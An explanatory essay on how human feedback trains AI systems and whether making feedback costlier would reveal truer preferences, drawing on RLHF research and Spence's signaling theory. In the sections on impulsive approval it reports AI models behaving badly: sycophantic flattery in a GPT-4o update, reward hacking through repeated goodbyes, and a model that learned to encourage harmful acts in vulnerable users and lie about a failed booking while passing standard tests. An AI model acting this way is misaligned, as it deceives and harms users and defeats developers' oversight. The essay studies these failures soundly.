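# Adding friction to feedback channels to learn what people really prefer from AI systems

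## How AI systems are trained on people's feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, then learns to follow instructions by imitating good example answers. RLHF usually comes after both. People pick the model's answers they like, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of that kind more likely. The method works partly because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

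A rater is anyone who gives such a judgment, whether a user tapping a button or a paid annotator. A feedback channel is any method the developer uses to collect these judgments. Most channels open to users ask for little more than a tap. Developers might learn more about what people really prefer by asking for something harder, such as a wait, a written reason, or one vote out of a limited supply. Whether they would depends a good deal on what happens to the taps they collect.

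### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to their landlord about a broken boiler, and the chatbot shows two drafts, one short and firm, the other longer and friendlier. The tenant picks the short one, and the company stores the request with both drafts and a record of which one was chosen.

One such record is of little use alone. With many thousands of them the company trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

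P(rater prefers A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives draft A a score of 1.5 and draft B a score of 0.5. The formula turns that gap of 1 into a 73% chance that a rater picks A. The tenant picked A, so the prediction was roughly right and training widens the gap a little. If the tenant had picked B, training would have pushed the scores the other way, and about 2.7 times as hard, because the formula gave that choice only a 27% chance. (Formally, training lowers −ln P of the choice the rater made, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B.) Only the gap matters, as Lambert notes when deriving the rule in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%.

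The formula can also estimate the gap from raters' choices. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best estimate is about 1, even if those 73 barely noticed a difference and the other 27 found A unusable. The formula doesn't account for preference intensity, meaning how much a rater cares which answer wins.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The company has the chatbot write new answers to a large set of requests, scores them, and updates the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, with reward signals from several sources at once. Maximizing the score alone could move the chatbot far from the model the company started with, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. They maximize the average score minus β times the drift, and a larger β keeps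 the chatbot closer to the starting model. After this step, the tenant's tap has made the letters the chatbot writes for everyone very slightly more likely to be short and firm.

Some methods leave out the reward model. *Direct preference optimization*, one of many methods that *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) surveys, adjusts the chatbot directly from the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It uses the same data that would train a reward model, including any faults in that data.

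A thumbs-up has no rejected answer to go with it, so developers have to handle it differently from a choice between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the hearts that users of the company's chatbot can leave on a reply by pressing and holding it. The team labeled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, and trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so the team raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. They then trained a Llama model using this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, that were built on annotators' judgments. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on hearts.

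A zero in that dataset may mean that the reply disappointed its reader, or that the reader liked it but didn't bother to leave a heart. Both cases go into training as mildly negative feedback. Making it harder to leave a heart would therefore change what a zero means as well as the number of ones.

### What the channels cost a rater

Clicking a thumbs button takes about as little effort as giving feedback can. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs buttons, while 29% had submitted a written comment. Their respondents leaned toward young, frequent users interested in AI, so both percentages are probably too high for users in general, but the gap between them is still informative. Nearly everyone who had given feedback called it easy.

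Users rarely leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though, even when it is easy. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and left a thumb on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The researchers thought developers lacked the motivation to interrupt their work. Less visibly, leaving a thumb can also share more than the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training leaves a thumb, the company can use the whole conversation around it.

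Side-by-side choices take more effort, because the user has to read a second answer they didn't ask for. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks which one the user prefers, and Google's *Feedback policies* describe the same practice in AI Studio. In a post titled *Stupid Feature* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the two replies were nearly identical except for a capital letter, that at other times both were wrong, and that they felt obliged to pick one. This is only one complaint, but it shows that this channel is less voluntary than a thumbs button, because the company chooses when to ask and a user who feels forced to answer can pick either reply regardless of preference.

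People visit public comparison sites specifically to compare AI models' answers. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, after which the site reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to vote as often as they like. The site ranks the models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, scoring whole models rather than single answers. It also shares conversation data with model developers after removing identifying details. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, who runs the company, reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. The company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

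That works out at one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This is only a rough guide to the response rate (the share of people who give feedback when they have the chance), because one of the site's modes has no voting and a single chat can produce several votes. Still, it is well above the 2% of conversations in which the Google developers left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Paid annotators put real effort into their feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset for which three to five annotators judged each pair of answers, said how much better the winner was, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions produced about 40,000 usable comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an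 average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to compare two long answers. The roughly 3,070 evaluations in *JudgmentBench* (2026), by professionals with a median of ten years' experience, took 242 hours and cost an estimated $48,500, or about $16 each. Lambert puts even a small annotation contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, and says a good part of the early batches will likely be thrown away.

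Developers pay annotators for their work, and annotators answer whatever comes up next in the queue. This lack of choice is the difference that matters most for friction, because extra effort can change who answers only where people are free not to answer. Thumbs and Arena votes are voluntary in that sense, and side-by-side prompts are voluntary to the extent that users can ignore them. If a developer asks paid annotators for a longer explanation, it pays more and perhaps gets better answers, but from more or less the same people, unless the work becomes so tedious that they quit.

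Users also give feedback without knowing it. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect annoyance or satisfaction in what developers typed after a response, and found it in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Friction doesn't apply to this kind of feedback, because users who don't know they are giving it can't be asked to make an extra effort to do so.

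### What friction can change

Developers get millions of pieces of quick feedback, such as thumbs-up taps, from anyone who chooses to give it, but they can't tell how much thought went into each one. Feedback that takes more effort comes with reasons, but there is far less of it and it comes from fewer people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after it proved flattering and overly agreeable, and named a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor.

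Friction is one possible way to get some of the care that a hired workforce provides without hiring one. Friction here means any time, effort, money or scarcity that someone deliberately attaches to giving feedback. Examples include a ten-second delay before the feedback buttons become active, a required reason, a login, and a limit of five votes a week. Reading two long answers also takes time, but that isn't friction because it is part of the task and nobody added it on purpose.

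**Having to give a reason can change a rater's answer.** Someone who has to write a sentence about why response A is better may go back, read response B properly and switch. How demanding this feels depends on the channel. When CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons for each, the time per comparison rose only from 419 to 455 seconds, since the annotators were already reading closely. A user who was only going to tap thumbs-up or thumbs-down needs many times more effort to write even one sentence.

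**Friction can change which raters respond.** Take 10,000 users, of whom 7,300 prefer A and 2,700 prefer B. If the same share of each group votes, the votes split 73 to 27 and the reward model learns a gap of about 1 in favor of A. Now suppose B's supporters are more committed, so that after friction is added, 3% of them vote but only 1% of A's supporters do. That gives 73 votes for A and 81 for B, and the reward model puts B slightly ahead, although no user's preference has changed. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who respond differ from those who don't.

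Friction can change how much a response reveals about preference intensity. A plain choice between two answers shows which one a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Developers can ask raters for the strength, as NVIDIA did, but that information often doesn't reach the model. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training. Meta used the stated strength to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank. Raters can also click "much better" as easily as "slightly better." A rater who gives up one of five weekly votes has at least shown that the comparison was worth a vote to them. Signaling theory makes this intuition precise.

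A single change to an interface can have all of these effects at once. If a developer starts requiring raters to give a reason and the share of votes for A drops from 73% to 60%, the raters may have thought harder, or the hasty ones may have left, and the developer can't tell which from the percentage alone.

### Three meanings of a "truer" preference

Whether the 60% is an improvement depends on what the developer was trying to measure. The simplest standard is stability, which means that the same rater would make the same choice if shown the same pair a week later. A stricter standard is endorsement on reflection, where the rater would stand by the choice after thinking it over or learning what was wrong with the answer. The third is representativeness, which requires the result to match what the entire user population would have said, including the 99% who never use the buttons.

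All of these stem from known problems with treating preferences as fixed. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert notes that people's preferences drift during and after labeling. He cites the economist Albert Hirschman for the idea that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone enjoys flattery but wishes they didn't. He also lists as open questions who does the labeling and whether judgments people make at work carry over to ordinary users.

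Feedback can meet one of these standards and fail another. A user who gives a thumbs-up to every compliment is giving perfectly stable feedback, but might be embarrassed to see a record of those ratings. A panel of specialists with an hour per question could produce judgments that each of them would defend but that most users of the product don't share.

Agreement between raters doesn't settle the matter either. The four annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues agreed only moderately on which answer was better, even at seven minutes per comparison (a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Wang and colleagues report a much higher 0.89 on a related measure, but they calculated it after keeping only the three closest judgments on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. This filtering was sensible if the discarded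 judgments were careless, but if they came from people with different tastes, it made the dataset more consistent and less representative.

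## Finding out what is wrong with the feedback

Before adding friction, a developer needs to know what is wrong with the feedback it already collects. A ten-second delay may deter people who tap without thinking, but it won't stop a group that has agreed to vote for the same model.

Five faults matter most for that decision. Some raters answer carelessly or give an answer with no real opinion behind it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Some impulsively approve replies they would rate lower a week later. A plain vote doesn't record how strong a preference is. Most users never respond at all, and a few people use the channel to skew the result in their favor. The table gives a test for each fault and a first guess at whether friction could help.

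| Fault | Test | Could friction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers and non-attitudes | Show raters the same item again later, reword it, or swap the order of the two answers | Probably, if people with no opinion are free to skip |
| Impulsive approval | Ask the same users again a week later; check whether the reward model scores agreeing with a mistake above correcting it | Sometimes, through a delay or a required reason |
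| Missing preference intensity | Take pairs with the same vote split and ask a sample of voters how much the choice mattered | Yes in principle, since people give up more for what they care about |
| Missing people | Compare rated with unrated conversations; survey a random sample of silent users | Rarely; a cost usually drives more people away |
| Manipulation | Look for bursts of similar votes; plant pairs with an obvious right answer | Partly; each fake vote costs more, but a determined group may pay |

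### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers have known about non-attitudes since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for non-attitudes in feedback on AI. They used two public datasets in which the same person had rated very similar items more than once. In PRISM, people scored replies from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

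The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 37%. The overall rate for PRISM is less certain, at 20% of 683 pairs in the main analysis but 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold.

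For the strictest test, the researchers kept only the 44 cases where an annotator had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator had scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgments that people form on the spot based on what they happen to notice. One person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

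The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. It also depends on how the researchers interpreted each case, and they counted erratic scores on a greeting as non-attitudes largely because it was a greeting. Some of these scores could be careless mistakes, although the researchers say inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

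Rewording gave similar results. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of annotators' paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to a reworded version. With only three pairs, the 17% may reflect those particular wordings as much as raters in general. For side-by-side comparisons, the equivalent check is to swap the positions of the two answers and see whether the rater still picks the same answer or again picks the one on the left.

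Purely random answers do limited damage. If 73% of people with an opinion prefer A, and 30% of all raters choose at random, the observed share for A falls to about 66%. The Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 1 to 0.67, but A still ranks higher. Inconsistent raters are a more serious problem if they lean one way, as Ghafouri and colleagues found they did.

To show this, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They divided the variance of the person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance they would expect from a random handful of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings within a theme were as scattered as randomly chosen ones. When they split the annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average.

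These 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves, although the abstract describes them as the shift in the mean after filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated small annotation jobs, drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the label on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when they kept only the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent half. Some of the flips may therefore come simply from halving the pool, and a comparison with random halves would show how many.

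Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also remove careful ones. For example, one annotator might give 90 to anything that mentions weapons, while another gives 90 to a request for bomb instructions and 10 to a question about the history of artillery. The second annotator is reading more carefully, but their ratings vary more within the theme, so they get a worse inconsistency ratio. Their average harm rating is also lower. If PluriHarms has many annotators like this, the filter removes some of its best raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost nothing about who was inconsistent, so filtering wouldn't obviously remove any one demographic group, but it would still select against people who find fewer things harmful.

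Despite these doubts about the filter, repeating items is a good test, and it is cheap for paid work. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 job, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. The test is hard to apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because few users leave enough of them to repeat any.

If the test finds non-attitudes, adding a little friction is a plausible remedy in a voluntary channel, since people with no opinion have little reason to make the extra effort. It is less promising for paid annotators, who can't skip. For them, a "no preference" option would probably work better than a longer form, which may only lead them to invent reasons.

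### Approval on impulse

OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it the following Monday. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI says a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The company calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

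OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before launch. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and a small live trial suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI gave the trial results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. This made it a poor check on a model trained partly on such ratings, because if flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will earn one in the trial too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

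Meta's work with hearts is better evidence of cause, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they put on hearts. The version with a moderate weight got 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The 28% gain came from the version with the heaviest weight, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heaviest, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half in both versions. In the training data, a message with "bye" in it was twice as likely as average to have a heart. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure.

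Hearts reflect more than impulse, though. The team chose them partly because users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is only a correlation, and people who enjoy a chatbot may well both leave hearts and return. The reward model trained on hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so hearts didn't measure accuracy.

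Some of the goodbyes arise because of when people give feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, which trained 15 successive versions of a model to play characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Users also left the model's clarifying questions unrated and rated the final answer instead. A reward model trained on these ratings learned to favor long answers over useful questions. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user sounded in earlier turns.

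Asking users about replies at random points in the conversation might fix this. A delay wouldn't, because a user who waits ten seconds at the end of a chat is still rating the goodbye.

Nie and colleagues used the thumbs model only as one of several scores for choosing example answers, not directly in reinforcement learning. They were cautious partly because of what happened with version 12. A reward model for user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but people who chatted with it engaged slightly less. Most of the reward in this project came from annotators' judgments, so this result suggests that optimizing too hard against any reward model is risky, whether or not it was trained on thumbs.

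A developer can test for approval bias before training anything. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), researchers took prompts in which the user had made a mistake, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. A developer can run the same comparison on its own reward model, with and without the thumbs data.

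Real ratings are consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with "disempowerment potential," in which an assistant risks weakening a user's own judgment. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline. Ratings left at the time can't show how those users felt later, so it would be worth asking them again after a week. If a user no longer likes the reply, they approved it on impulse, and a delay or a required reason might have helped. If they still like it, they have a stable preference that friction is unlikely to remove and that the developer may not want to train on.

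An older experiment suggests that averages can hide the worst cases. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, 2% of these users would approve if the model encouraged something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

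The users were simulated and the models are now old, so this shows that targeting can happen but not how often it does. It still matters because friction could increase that 2%'s share of the feedback. If added friction left them as willing to respond as before but cut everyone else's response rate by two-thirds, the 2% would supply almost 6% of the feedback.

### Intensity, missing people and manipulation

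Repeating a question gives some idea of how strong a preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. But a steady preference doesn't always matter to the person. A user may pick British spelling every time yet hardly mind when the chatbot gets it wrong.

To find out whether its data fails to capture how strongly people feel, a developer could take pairs of answers that split raters 60 to 40 and ask a sample of those raters what difference it would have made to get the answer they voted against. On one pair they may say "none," while on another the minority may say that the winning recipe ignored their allergy. The case for friction is strongest when the data misses such differences, and the main choice is then whether raters should have to give up time, votes or money.

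Results from Han and colleagues weakly suggest that people put more effort into feedback when their preference is stronger. A heart, which takes a long press, predicted 8% higher odds that a user came back, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. But a heart also has a warmer meaning than a thumbs-up, and we can't tell from this comparison whether the effort or the meaning explains the difference.

People missing from the feedback are easier to spot, since the developer has logs of both rated and unrated conversations. At Meta, hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and chats where people were bonding with the AI. If companionship made up 10% of conversations and its users left hearts five times as often as everyone else, they would supply 36% of the hearts. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play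 and image generation. A reward model could use that variation to predict ratings from the type of conversation, without learning anything about quality.

To learn whether silent users have different preferences from responders who chat about the same things, the developer has to pick some silent users at random and work hard to get answers from most of them, perhaps by paying them. Comparing logs won't reveal this difference. Statistical weighting can correct some of the imbalance afterwards. Adding friction will usually make the imbalance worse, unless it happens to most discourage the groups that already respond too much.

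Manipulation can be casual. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people typed to chatbots in two large collections of conversations, LMSYS (from Chatbot Arena) and WildChat. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these prompts, they found users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. These users probably only wanted to influence the chat they were in, but if a developer trains on their praise, it also influences the next model. Han and colleagues tried to remove such data with a safety classifier, but the filter barely helped, so they left the data in and relied on a separate safety reward.

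Planted pairs with an obvious right answer will catch bots and people clicking at random. They are less likely to catch a strategic rater, someone who misreports their judgment to sway the result, because that person can answer honestly on every pair except the ones they care about. Friction makes every vote take more effort, whether honest or dishonest, and the strategic rater may have more reason to make that effort. Organized attacks through feedback raise further problems, especially once software can cast the votes.

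### What cheap feedback is still good for

Quick feedback contains real information. When Han and colleagues went back over ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the scores from their hearts model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had received. This shows that hearts are predictable, but not that they are worth pursuing. A better argument comes from a small study by Nie and colleagues, in which their thumbs-up model and their annotator-based reward model produced similar win rates between versions. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

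Users also give a lot of feedback in the conversation itself. Liu and colleagues labeled every user turn after the first in 108 conversations and found that feedback made up more than half of the later ones. Most of it was negative, such as rephrasing a request or pointing out an error. Training on this feedback gave mixed results. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite the disappointing answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained small models on the rewrites. One model trained on rewrites that used complaints from WildChat scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, against 6.38 for training on answers rewritten from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and harder tasks, it scored lower, 23.4 against 28.0. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may hurt performance when the instructions are already clear.

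Another possible explanation is that the AI judges used in such tests overlook what the feedback fixed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them, with or without simulated feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With feedback from real conversations, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

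The results with real feedback are weaker than they look. An AI system decided whether each problem had been fixed, and human annotators barely agreed with it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors). A revision written with access to the complaint will also tend to do what the complaint asked, whether or not the user was right. The tests with planted errors avoid both problems, but their feedback came from a model that already had information identifying the error. The study therefore gives good evidence that a user who notices a real mistake can tell a developer something an AI judge would miss, but it doesn't show how often users notice such mistakes.

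Not all of this feedback is useful for training a model that everyone shares. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48% of complaints that an AI system classified as relevant to anyone asking the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan is giving useful feedback, but mainly about what that user wants.

Quick praise is less reliable than quick complaints. Users approve of flattery, goodbyes and compliance with bad requests. People may complain because they dislike being corrected, but they often explain what to fix. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the replies people complained about, so most complaints weren't from users angry at being told no. A developer could try asking for a reason only with a thumbs-up and leaving thumbs-down as a single tap. This would lower the ratio of praise to complaints even if the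 model stayed the same, so the developer couldn't compare the ratios from before and after the change.

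## When a cost makes feedback more believable

If a chatbot requires a written reason with every thumbs-up, some users will stop giving a thumbs-up. The developer hopes these will be the users who had little to say, but that depends on how the effort of writing compares with what each user gets out of responding. Economists worked out this comparison in the 1970s for employers who couldn't tell good job applicants from bad ones.

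### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer facing two groups of applicants. Workers in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. The employer can see how much education applicants have, but not which group they belong to. Education teaches nothing useful in this model, but it comes more easily to Group II. Counting time and unpleasantness as well as money, y units of education cost a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2.

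Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying beyond y* earns nothing extra, and neither does stopping partway, so each applicant chooses between 0 and y*. A Group I worker skips education if

1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1

and a Group II worker gets it if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

With any requirement between 1 and 2, only Group II workers choose to study, so the employer's belief about education is right. At y* = 1.5, a worker who doesn't study gets 1, while studying would leave a Group I worker with 0.5 and a Group II worker with 1.25. Education is then a costly signal, an act that is informative because people without the relevant quality wouldn't find it worth the cost.

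Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 units improves the sorting "not one bit," in Spence's words, and only uses up more effort. Sometimes no available requirement can separate the groups. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit wouldn't distinguish the groups and three would be too much for everybody. A developer could have the same problem if its only options were a one-second tap and a login that takes a minute.

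In another stable outcome, everyone pays and the employer learns nothing. This happens when employers assume the worst of anyone without the education, so that all applicants get it. Paid annotation can work like this. If annotators have to justify each choice to get paid, they all write something, and the fact that they wrote it doesn't show who cared. (What they wrote may still be useful.)

In Spence's model, an employer sees how productive people are after hiring them, so it can correct a mistaken belief. A developer that adds a ten-second delay sees only fewer votes. Unless it asks some voters and non-voters how much the outcome mattered to them, it can keep believing indefinitely that the people who cared most voted despite the delay.

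### The same condition for raters

In Spence's model, the two groups stand to gain the same wage but face different costs. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, point out that sorting also works if everyone faces the same cost but some people gain more. Feedback seems at first to fit the second case better, because a ten-second delay lasts ten seconds for everyone.

Let v be what being heard is worth to a rater, measured in seconds they would be willing to give up, and let c be the number of seconds it takes to respond. A rater responds if v is greater than c. The cost therefore separates the raters who care from the rest if

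v of the rest < c < v of those who care.

This is the separating condition. Suppose 1,000 users each get the same two recipes from a chatbot. The choice matters to 100 of them, perhaps because they are cooking for someone with an allergy, and they would spend up to 30 seconds giving feedback. The other 900 would spend up to 3 seconds. A tap takes 1 second, so everybody taps. Recipe A gets 60% of the votes from the 900, and recipe B gets 80% of the votes from the 100, so A wins by 560 votes to 440.

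Now the developer keeps the buttons inactive for 10 seconds, so responding takes 11 seconds in total. The 900 leave, and B wins by 80 votes to 20. Any total between 3 and 30 seconds would produce the same votes, and at 31 seconds nobody would vote.

If seconds are a fair measure of how much people care, B should win, because B's supporters would give up 3,480 seconds in total to be heard and A's would give up 2,220. But a delay can also produce the same 80 to 20 result when A should win. Suppose being heard were worth 12 seconds to each of the 900 people with mild preferences, and responding took 20. All 900 would still leave, but A's supporters would now give up 7,080 seconds in total to be heard, and B's 6,720. Even a delay that perfectly separates strong preferences from mild ones shows only who would wait that long to be heard, and 900 mild preferences can together outweigh 100 strong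 ones.

### When the same delay costs people different amounts

Losing ten seconds can bother a nurse between patients but not someone waiting for a bus. To allow for this, let k be how much a particular person minds losing a second, with 1 as the average. A rater now responds if v is greater than k × c, or equivalently if v/k is greater than c.

Suppose half of the 100 users who care are busy, with a k of 3, so they will wait up to 30/3 = 10 seconds. Suppose also that a third of the 900 who hardly care are bored, with a k of 0.2, so they will wait up to 3/0.2 = 15 seconds. The developer can't choose a delay that keeps the busy users and gets rid of the bored ones, because it would have to be both under 10 seconds and over 15.

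At 11 seconds, the voters are 50 people who care and 300 who don't. If each group splits as before, A wins by 190 votes to 160, or 54%. The developer started with 56% for A, so it has lost almost two-thirds of its votes and learned almost nothing. Spence noted that random variation in signaling costs would keep employers from telling applicants apart perfectly. Here the variation is large enough to make the sorting useless, even though every rater who cares values being heard ten times as much as every rater who doesn't.

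### What a single rating is worth

We have assumed so far that the people with the most at stake are also those who most want to be heard, which is doubtful for a model that millions of people use.

Suppose a better model would save a user an hour over the next year, and one rating has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether they get it. (Meta's reward model for hearts learned from a million examples, so this isn't an absurd guess.) The expected benefit of rating is 0.0036 seconds, much less than a tap takes. For a user with ten times as much at stake, it is 0.036 seconds. If people gave feedback only to get a better model for themselves, hardly anyone would do it, and adding even one second would drive away the people who care along with everyone else. Voting raises the same puzzle, since one vote almost never decides an election.

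People do leave ratings, so they must have other reasons. Some may overestimate their influence or tap out of habit. Some may be thinking of other users. If a rating has a one-in-a-million chance of saving each of ten million users an hour, it saves ten hours on average. A rater who values a stranger's time at a thousandth of their own would then be willing to spend 36 seconds on it. Friction could work well on people like this, because they would respond when they thought the answer mattered to many users.

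Others have an expressive motive. They give feedback for the satisfaction of saying it, not to change an outcome. Many of the thumbs-ups and hearts that Meta's users left at goodbyes and in companionship chats were probably expressive, since someone thanking a chatbot is rarely trying to adjust its training.

For an expressive rater, v is the strength of the urge to speak, so friction keeps the people who feel that urge most strongly. A user who got a slightly wrong answer about a tax deadline has more to lose from a bad model than one who has just spent an affectionate hour with a companion character, but the companion user is more likely to sit through a ten-second delay to leave a heart. Requiring a reason may not deter some of these raters at all, since a user who is furious with a chatbot may enjoy having a box to write in.

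Friction can still be useful, because strong feelings and high stakes often go together. For example, a user has good reason to be angry if the chatbot has ignored their allergy twice. But the developer has to check that this link holds in its own channel. Experiments that charge people for leaving a rating can test part of the theory.

### Feedback that changes the rater's own results

Negligible influence is mostly not a problem when a rating changes what the rater gets next. A user who tells a chatbot that its answers are too long, and then gets shorter ones, benefits directly from the effort. A "not interested" button in a music app works the same way. In these cases, a rater with more at stake has more to gain from giving feedback.

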